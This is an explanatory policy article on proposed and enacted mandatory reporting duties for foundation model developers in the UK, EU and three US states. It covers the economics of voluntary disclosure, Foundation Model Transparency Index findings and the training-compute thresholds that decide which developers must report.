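# Mandatory reporting by foundation model developers and what regulators need to know

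## What a reporting duty is and where the proposal came from

Mandatory reporting by foundation model developers is regulation that requires companies building large AI models to give a public authority specified information about those models. This might include the data behind a model, its safety test results, the companies that supply and use it, or the accidents it has caused. British research institutes set out detailed proposals in 2023. By the end of 2026, the European Union and three American states had some version of this requirement in law, but the United Kingdom, where the proposals first circulated, did not.

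### Models, developers and training runs

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The same model may write letters, describe photographs and produce computer code, and other companies can build it into their own products. The standard early example is OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, which powered the chatbot ChatGPT and soon also Microsoft's Bing search engine and a paid version of the language app Duolingo. EU law calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the limit of current capability. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is now far behind the frontier.

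A developer trains a model, and a deployer builds it into a product or service. Some companies do both, but a small firm selling software to hospitals will usually pay for access to another organisation's model. That firm may know little about the data the model was trained on or how the model behaved in testing, and the developer knows far more about both.

A model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a training run, which can last for months, computers adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The American state laws apply to developers whose runs reach 10^26 FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need almost four months. Developers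 plan runs of that size in advance, so the start of one is a natural time to tell a government.

### Reporting, disclosure, inspection, audit and licensing

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to a public authority, either at set times, as with a quarterly summary, or after set events, such as an accident. The authority may keep what it learns confidential. A company that has only promised to keep a ministry informed has no such duty. Other industries have long had reporting duties. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) gives two examples: European data protection law requires companies to tell regulators about data breaches within 72 hours, and many countries have national systems for reporting workplace injuries.

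Four other legal tools are easy to confuse with reporting. Suppose an invented company, Merrick, is about to train its largest model yet.

Under a reporting duty, Merrick would send the authority a notice with details such as the start date and the compute it expects to use, and later a summary of its own safety tests. Merrick would not have to wait for a reply. The authority would learn something nobody else outside the company knew, but it would have to rely on Merrick's account.

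Public disclosure would instead require Merrick to publish a document on its website. Researchers and customers could read it, but so could competitors and criminals, which gives Merrick a reason to write less. California's law requires both public disclosure and reports to government. According to a summary by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company.

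Inspection would require Merrick to let officials, or experts acting for them, examine its data and records and run their own tests on the model. Regulators would then not have to depend on Merrick's account, but they would need skilled staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought regulators probably could not feasibly audit more than a fraction of AI systems and suggested that they concentrate on those that are high-risk, poorly understood or otherwise opaque.

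Merrick would bear the cost of an independent audit. It would have to hire an outside party with no financial stake in the result and hand over the necessary records. How much the audit reveals depends on what the auditor has to check. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but METR reads the statute as requiring auditors to check whether a developer followed the required procedures, including its own published safety framework, and not whether its models are safe.

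Licensing is the only one of the five under which Merrick would have to apply and wait for permission, which could be refused. Illinois has a slightly similar rule. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. But the developer can comply by filing the statement, renewing it every year and paying a fee, without having to convince the state that the model should be allowed.

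### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal of July 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines or data protection, and gave them five broad principles to apply. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, responded in July with 18 recommendations. One of its objections was that existing regulators mostly look at technology at the point of use. A foundation model is built before that point and used in many products across many sectors, and a regulator that finds a fault in one product may not be able to tell whether the deployer or the developer should fix it.

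Recommendation 16 of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) was that government should begin to introduce mandatory reporting for developers of foundation models operating in the UK. It named four kinds of information:

- notice when leading developers begin large-scale training runs of new models
- access to the data used to train models
- results from in-house audits, meaning a developer's own tests and risk assessments
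- supply-chain data

The proposal explains the notice of training runs in a paragraph but covers the other three items in a single sentence, with no format, deadline or named recipient. It is better read as a list of things a regulator would want than as a draft law. "Access" to training data also goes beyond reporting, because it would let an authority inspect the dataset itself instead of relying on the developer's description.

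The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to start without a statute. In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The institute proposed building on that promise by having the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce develop and pilot the requirements with industry, at first voluntarily or by contract. Parliament would make them binding later. Contracts were attractive because the government could secure them quickly, whereas parliamentary time was scarce. The proposal drew partly on a voluntary information-sharing scheme that Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone had outlined for the Centre for the Governance of AI a few weeks before, and the institute referred readers to it for details.

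It gave two main reasons. The first was early warning. If officials knew that a large training run had begun, they could prepare for the model's effects "rather than being caught unaware". The companion report on monitoring is more cautious, saying it "remains to be seen" how much time government would need and what it could do with that time. This is a fair worry, because even months of notice before a release would be of little use to a department with no plan for using them.

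The second reason was to help enforce existing laws. The Ada Lovelace Institute called the compliance of many widely available models with data protection law, the Equality Act 2010 and intellectual property law "questionable". It said these laws were difficult to enforce mainly because the models and their training datasets were opaque. A data protection regulator, for instance, cannot easily judge whether a developer used personal data lawfully without knowing what data the developer used. On this argument, reporting gives regulators the facts they need to apply existing standards and sets no new standard of conduct for developers, so the case for it does not depend on AI posing any novel danger.

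*Keeping an eye on AI*, the companion report, supports the proposal with a broader argument that governments need data to make AI policy, just as they need inflation statistics to manage the economy. At the time, the government depended on what companies chose to release, and they were releasing less. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, training method and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that a company can have good reasons to keep such details from the public, but objected that the company alone decided whether the government could know them. It also suggested a single central body to deal with developers and pass information on, so that regulators would not each send the same company overlapping and possibly conflicting demands.

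The main report says the duty should cover "all powerful foundation models" made available in the UK. It rejects limiting the duty to frontier models because that term is hard to define and its meaning will shift over time. But the institute did not define "powerful", which is at least as hard to define. The companion report suggests a narrower duty. If companies did not volunteer information, a statutory duty could apply to systems above a risk threshold based on compute or particular capabilities. The legislators who acted first mostly set thresholds of this kind.

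### From promises to law

Several governments moved from voluntary commitments to binding rules over the next three years.

- On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among many other things directed that developers of the largest models report to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.
- The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with its rules for them since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.
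- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law of its kind.
- New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in amended form on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note, it is the first state law to add a yearly independent audit. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the audits a year later.

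The three state laws share a template of definitions, thresholds and structure, to which Illinois added features of its own, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The executive order lasted less than fifteen months, which shows how easily a duty can end when it rests on a president's signature alone.

### What the United Kingdom has done since

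Britain adopted the institutional part of the 2023 advice but not the legal part. The Foundation Model Taskforce became what is now the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists and, with developers' consent, tests advanced models, including some that are not yet public. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, and found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It wrote that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. The ten gaps it listed include the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of mandatory incident reporting.

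The government has made limited progress on incident reporting. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the country cannot "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. The Cabinet Office's announcement that day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), said ministers would consider how serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported, using the regime of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before Parliament. A government amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment concerns learning how AI cyber incidents happen, and the detail will come later through secondary legislation and consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain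 is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. It is hard to say which reading is right until the secondary legislation exists.

A general law on frontier AI looks less likely. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected one in a BBC interview and also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* that Reynolds was concerned Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated alone. Officials reportedly also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms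 for AI sold in Britain. Both sides accept that the institute sees new models because their developers allow it to. Reynolds therefore wants to avoid provoking the developers, while the committee wants to stop depending on their goodwill.

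## The case for making developers report

Reynolds and the Commons committee disagree about whether a government can rely on what developers choose to tell it. That is one part of a longer argument for a reporting duty, which its supporters seldom set out in full. It has six premises:

1. Regulators need certain facts about foundation models to enforce the law and to prepare for new capabilities.
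2. Developers hold those facts, and outsiders cannot get them.
3. Developers do not volunteer enough of them.
4. The law can aim a duty at the right developers and get true reports from them.
5. Regulators can act on what they receive.
6. The gain exceeds the cost.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. For example, if developers already volunteered enough information, a reporting duty would add only paperwork. This section tests the first three premises, which together imply that governments lack information they need, and later sections test the rest.

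### What regulators need to know

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, drew up a detailed list of what developers might report and to whom. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the list is partly the industry's own. It has three categories:

- **Development and deployment.** This covers the design, compute, data and training methods of current and upcoming training runs, and the uses of each model. Only governments would receive it.
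- **Risks and harms.** This covers safety test results, accidents and near misses, and evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive it.
- **Mitigations.** This covers safeguards against misuse, security standards and the screening of staff and customers, including cases where these failed. It would go to the same recipients as information on risks and harms.

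The split is meant to protect commercial secrets. A competitor would learn that someone had used a model to break into a network, but not how the developer had trained it. Developers would see each other's safety reports only if they contributed their own. Kolt and colleagues admit that safety information and commercial secrets overlap, because a technique for making a model behave safely may also help make it a better product.

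Some items on the list have an obvious use. If a developer reports which biology papers and datasets it trained a model on, and whether the model could explain how to make a pandemic pathogen, national security experts could ask for further tests or tighter controls on who uses the model. Without the report, they would have to guess which models to worry about. Other items are harder to justify. The cybersecurity list includes an inventory of all the software components in a training run, and Kolt and colleagues do not say which decision each item would inform. Regulators clearly need some of these facts, but a law requiring the whole list would need more justification.

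*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" over when governments should prepare for AI risks, a phrase it takes from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence and capabilities suddenly jump, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour policies that produce evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harms.

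A reporting duty makes the dilemma less severe but does not remove it, because the duty would itself be adopted on weak evidence. If the danger turns out to be small, the duty will have done much less harm than a ban. Reporting helps only if the danger shows up in a report before it causes harm, and capabilities could jump suddenly between one report and the next.

### Whether outsiders can find out for themselves

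Anyone can test a released model by giving it tasks, and researchers publish estimates of how much compute went into the largest ones. But outsiders cannot test a model that a company has not released, and they cannot reliably find out what a model was trained on by questioning it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how much information outsiders lack. In this recurring study, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven wrote their own reports for the study. For the other six, the researchers searched company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings, and an AI agent ran a parallel search.

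On 59% of the indicators about a model's inputs, such as data and compute, the only companies that scored were those that had written their own reports. The figure was 17% for indicators about the model itself and 22% for those about its release and use. Part of the gap between companies that wrote reports and those that declined reflects their attitude to disclosure, since those that declined also did somewhat worse on six indicators that any outsider could check. But the pattern still fits the case for mandatory reporting, because experts who searched for weeks found a fair amount about how companies release their models and very little about how they build them.

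The California report relied on developers in the same way. Much of its evidence that risks had grown in early 2025 came from the companies' own documents. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. The state's advisers knew about these risks largely because the developers had chosen to publish them. This supports the claim that developers hold the facts, but complicates the claim that they withhold them.

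Bommasani and colleagues also draw on the history of oil and tobacco, but say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Tobacco companies ran campaigns to make the public doubt that smoking was harmful, even as their own research confirmed it.

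Tobacco is a weaker precedent for mandatory reporting than it first looks, because officials already knew the main danger of smoking when they began to regulate cigarettes. Independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General endorsed the finding in 1964. The first American rule, in 1966, required one line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The industry cast doubt on the evidence and lobbied against stronger warnings. A reporting duty might have exposed this deception sooner, but it would not obviously have led to stronger rules. Scientists could study smokers without the tobacco companies' help, so the argument for reporting is better for AI, where they cannot study an unreleased model unless its developer cooperates.

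### Why a good developer might disclose without a law

According to a well-known economic argument, none of this requires compulsion. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) showed that a seller who can prove the quality of a product will, under certain conditions, reveal it voluntarily. Paul Milgrom produced a game-theoretic version at about the same time.

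Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers cannot look inside, but they know the seller has counted. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If a box is labeled "at least six", buyers can infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said so. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by telling the whole truth.

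To prove this in general, let *p*₁ be the most that buyers would pay for a bad product if they knew its quality, and *p*₂ the most they would pay for a good one, so *p*₂ is higher. Suppose sellers of both make the same statement. Buyers cannot tell the products apart, so they will offer a price between *p*₁ and *p*₂. The seller of the good product can then earn more by stating its exact quality and charging *p*₂, so the two sellers will not keep making the same statement. The same argument applies to any two qualities. In the end, buyers can infer a product's quality from whatever its seller says, or from the seller's silence. Economists call this unravelling.

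Sellers often choose not to disclose the quality of their products. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, takes up why as its first theoretical question. In theory, customers would assume that a foundation model developer who said nothing about safety tests had bad results, so careful developers would publish theirs to avoid suspicion, and a law against lying would be enough. By the same reasoning, every restaurant except the worst gains by displaying its hygiene grade, yet in 1998 the American restaurant industry's trade association fought a rule that would have made restaurants in Los Angeles County display theirs.

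The usual explanation is that one or more of the argument's conditions fail. Several fail for foundation models.

**Claims have to be truthful and easy to check.** *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a later paper on the same theory, stresses that the result depends on fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers honest. A customer can count apples after buying them but cannot easily check a claim that a model is safe. Even a published test score is hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the answers if the test questions were in its training data. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions.

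**Voluntary disclosure works only if buyers know that the seller knows the product's quality.** *Certification Design with Common Values*, a paper on quality labels, credits Dye (1985) with showing that when some sellers are uninformed, those who know their products are bad keep quiet and pass for sellers who never found out. A developer that discovered a dangerous capability can likewise pass for one that never tested for it. Kolt and colleagues warn that having to disclose results gives a developer a reason not to test rigorously, so a reporting duty might even make this worse.

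**Disclosure has to be free.** Suppose that the apple boxes are equally likely to hold any number from 0 to 100, that buyers pay £1 an apple and that proving the count costs the seller £20. Sellers with fewer than 40 apples then stay silent. Buyers pay £20 for an unlabelled box, because that is what those sellers' boxes are worth on average, while a seller with 30 apples would keep only £10 after paying for proof. For a developer, the main costs are lawsuits and lost trade secrets. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright litigation discourages companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing risks could expose them to claims from customers.

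**Voluntary disclosure depends on the audience agreeing about what is good.** Every buyer of apples wants more of them, but a developer that describes a huge collection of books in its training data may impress customers and give authors grounds to sue. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) links non-disclosure to uncertainty about an audience's preferences, and cites a finding that top business schools are the least likely to publicise their rankings.

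**Buyers have to be willing to pay for the quality in question.** This condition matters most here. In Grossman's model, the seller discloses quality because buyers will then pay more. Someone choosing a coding assistant will pay more for better code, but probably not for proof that the same model cannot help a stranger make a pathogen. Most of the people who would be harmed are not customers, so the developer earns little by disclosing what those people would want to know. Better tests and confidential channels might fix some of the other failures, but they would not give the developer this missing incentive.

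The theory does better where its conditions come closer to holding. The three highest scorers in the 2025 Index, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. But Amazon, the only other company in that group, scored 39, and four companies are too few to prove much. The pattern also doesn't help a regulator concerned mainly with frontier models, since the companies thought to have trained the largest models disclosed the least about compute.

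### What the Transparency Index shows

The Index began in October 2023. In the latest edition, two researchers separately scored every company on each indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' own searches | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' reports | 58 | 85 |
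| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' reports, searches for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in transparency in 2024 came from asking developers for information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that developers shared new information on an average of about 16 indicators each.

The 17-point drop in 2025 is hard to interpret because both the indicators and the companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several of the old ones stricter. They also added companies that scored badly, such as xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Comparing only the nine companies that appear in both editions removes the effect of the added companies, but not of the changed indicators. Seven of those nine still fell, including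 Meta from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM and Writer rose.

Specific facts that companies stopped disclosing are better evidence. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training dataset. In 2025 neither disclosed the same information for its newer model. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Openness probably declined, but it is unclear by how much.

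The lowest scores in 2025 were for the properties of training data (15%), how much people use the models and for what (25%), compute (26%) and the models' impact, including who uses them and in which products (29%). The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for much of the same information two years earlier. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from their own tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues' explanation is that good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas a published risk could be used against the company in court.

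The Index measures public disclosure, and a company may tell the AI Security Institute things that it tells nobody else. A low score therefore shows that the public lacks information but only suggests that governments do too. Companies earn points for sufficiently specific answers, which may still be wrong. They chose the models for scoring in May 2025 or earlier, before the EU's rules for general-purpose models applied, so the results cannot show whether those rules work. The California report cites the Index as evidence of secrecy, but the two are not fully independent because Rishi Bommasani helped lead both. Even so, the Index supports the claim that developers do not volunteer enough information, most strongly for training data and compute.

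### Whether to ask for less, or for more

Asking companies for information clearly achieves something, as the 2024 Index shows, so one response to this evidence is that governments should keep asking and use the powers they already have. The security of model weights is another example. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included protecting their weights, but by the end of 2024 eleven had published nothing about how they were doing so. When companies were asked directly for the 2025 Index, eight of 13 described their measures. But companies can stop answering, and many did when the researchers came back the next year. Each company also has reason to fear that it will take the commercial risk of reporting while its rivals stay silent. Kolt and colleagues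 suggest a voluntary remedy, in which developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. A legal duty addresses the same fear more simply because it binds every developer.

Existing powers can provide more of the information regulators need than supporters of new laws sometimes acknowledge. Courts and regulators can already demand documents, and they can ask precise questions where a standard form would collect general answers. But they usually act late. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the Morris worm, a self-copying program released by a student in 1988 that disabled or infected 5% to 10% of all computers on the internet within a day. Prosecutors won a conviction under an existing law, but the security flaws remained. Litigation forced tobacco companies to disclose their internal evidence, but only decades after they had gathered it. Investigators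 also have to suspect something before they can ask about it, which is difficult when no one outside the company knows about the relevant model or test.

Some developers favour a light reporting law. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each model, a summary of its tests and safeguards. It suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. The proposal would make it illegal for developers to lie about complying with their frameworks, partly so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. Anthropic called this a "practical first step" and argued that rigid government standards would do harm because methods of testing models go out of date within months. It also argued that a law, unlike voluntary commitments, would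 stop companies, including Anthropic, from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful.

That is a significant concession from a company that already published such documents voluntarily. But the proposal would require disclosures that Anthropic was already fairly good at making. In the 2025 Index, it scored 80% on safeguards and 60% on risks, but zero on compute and on the properties of its training data, neither of which the proposal covers. The proposal also calls only for public disclosure, with no confidential report to an authority, so a regulator would not receive anything too sensitive to publish. Anthropic's argument about withdrawal is a reason for a wider duty than the one it proposed, since companies have withdrawn facts about data and compute as well.

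Others think that reporting is too little, because a developer could accurately report a serious risk and release the model anyway. Binding rules have worked elsewhere. The United States has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, and its road safety agency credits them with saving more than 8,900 lives a year. The usual reply is that legislators knew what a seat belt should do, whereas nobody yet knows which rules would make a frontier model safe, and reports would help them find out. This is a good reason to start with reporting, but not to stop there. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call transparency "often insufficient" for accountability. Their account of tobacco regulation also raises a more specific worry, that a weak disclosure rule can block a stronger one. South Dakota considered requiring a skull and crossbones on cigarette packets, but weaker federal regulation overrode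 the states' efforts to pass stricter rules. People who want binding safety rules can therefore support a reporting law, but they should check whether it would block stricter laws.

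## Which developers and models have to report

Part of the argument's fourth premise was that the law can aim a reporting duty at the right developers. Legislators usually try to do this by setting a threshold on something measurable about a model or company, and every developer above it has to report. All four existing laws use training compute, and the three American state laws also use the developer's revenue. METR gives these thresholds and dates.

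| Law | Training compute | Developer's yearly revenue | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, but the AI Office can exempt a model above the line or add one below it | No test | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million for most duties | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million for most duties | 1 January 2027 |
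| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million for most duties | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 1 January 2028 |

The American figure of 10^26 FLOP comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado writes that there is "no strong technical basis" for these definitions.

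The state laws have two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained a model above the compute threshold, or has started training one that it intends to take above it. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), smaller frontier developers have fewer duties but must still report serious safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators raised it in response to opposition and also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation.

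New York's scope differs from California's in two ways, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*: New York exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

The EU also has tiers, with lighter duties on technical documentation and copyright beginning at 10^23 FLOP, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Models above 10^25 FLOP are presumed to belong in the higher tier, but a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model below that threshold.

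### Estimating training compute

A standard formula gives a rough estimate for models trained on text:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

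Suppose Merrick, the invented company from earlier, trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training uses 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well above the EU threshold but only about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. To cross the American threshold with a model of the same size, Merrick would need about 42 trillion tokens.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those go into the formula. DeepSeek's V3, released by the Chinese company in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. If every parameter had been active, the figure would have been about 6 × 10^25. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53 would miss DeepSeek's latest models, even though US government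 testing found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The main advantage of using compute is that Merrick can do this calculation before training starts and know whether the law will apply. A regulator can't easily check the answer, because developers seldom publish both numbers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning. Companies decided for themselves whether it covered them, and so few complied that the rule may have had little effect.

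### How many models each line catches

The best recent count relies on estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By these estimates, about 18 models were above the EU threshold, and three of them, from two companies, were also above the American one.

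The American count is almost certainly too low. All three models came out in 2025, and someone has very likely trained a larger one since. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute only when enough information is public, and the leading developers disclose little. METR names Google and Anthropic, as well as OpenAI and xAI, among the companies that the state laws govern. If researchers who specialise in this can't tell how many companies a law covers, a state emergency office probably can't either.

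The number of models above the threshold will also grow. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and argues that a law meant for a handful of systems would then burden the developers of many harmless ones. This somewhat overstates the problem, because one company may release dozens of those models and the revenue test would still exempt small developers from most duties. But if the threshold stays at 10^26, it will eventually cover many models that are not at the frontier.

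California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of covered developers and models. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify that. Only the legislature can change the definitions, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself through a type of regulation called a delegated act. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a similar arrangement for American federal law, in which Congress would write a general definition and an agency would issue and update a more technical one. Letting a regulator make updates seems better suited to a number that may go out of date in two years, although it also makes it easier for a hostile administration to raise the threshold until it covers nobody.

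### Hard cases

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, can produce a model that is more capable than its training compute suggests. Suppose Merrick has its 400-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens, and then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. The training takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds, but the small model may have much of the large one's ability.

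The state laws do not mention distillation. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed the clause. CSIS suggests they realised that it would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. In the EU, a recital to the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the compute that counts towards the threshold. Generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction, so Merrick's 10 trillion tokens would add 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, but the AI Office could still designate the model.

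The laws handle reinforcement learning better. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. The state laws and the EU both count this compute along with the original run. If Merrick used another 7 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning for its large model, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^26 and cross the American threshold. This could happen months after the model's release, and it is hard for outsiders to detect because the simple formula does not show how many attempts the model made.

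None of the four laws counts the computing a model uses to answer questions. A model can often solve harder problems if it works through many more steps before answering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that developers' growing use of this technique threatens rules based on the scale of pretraining, the long first stage of training. Merrick could sell one version of its model that answers immediately and another that uses a thousand times as much computing per question. The thresholds would treat both versions the same, though the AI Office could designate the model because of what the slower version can do.

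When a firm fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model, the better reading of the states' definitions is that the original developer has to report and the firm does not, although the wording leaves some room for argument. Suppose a hospital software firm fine-tunes a model whose original developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The firm's version may count as a frontier model, because the definition adds the computing used in the original run to that used in any later fine-tuning. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and the firm has used very little. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies the policy should cover as one of the design choices facing California.

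Under the European Commission's clearer guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this case, that threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, far beyond the hospital firm's means.

Finally, a company might train ten models at 9 × 10^25 FLOP each. Together they would use nine times the American threshold, but none of the state laws would apply, because the threshold applies to each model separately. All ten would be above the EU threshold. Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has not become law, would address this by covering developers that spent more than $5 million on a model's compute and more than $100 million on compute for all their models over the previous 12 months.

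### Alternatives to a compute line

The most direct alternative is to cover models with dangerous capabilities, such as those that score above a set level on tests of finding software flaws. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, write such a definition and keep it current. This definition would cover a dangerous distilled model and leave out a large but harmless one. However, nobody knows a model's capabilities until it has been trained, which is too late to trigger a duty to give notice of training. Experts also disagree about which tests to trust, and a developer that never tested for a dangerous capability could honestly say it had no reason to think the law applied.

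Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold works best as an easy first filter for selecting models to examine more closely. The EU's approach is close to this, since developers can contest their classification and officials can also examine models below the threshold. The state laws instead use compute as the final test.

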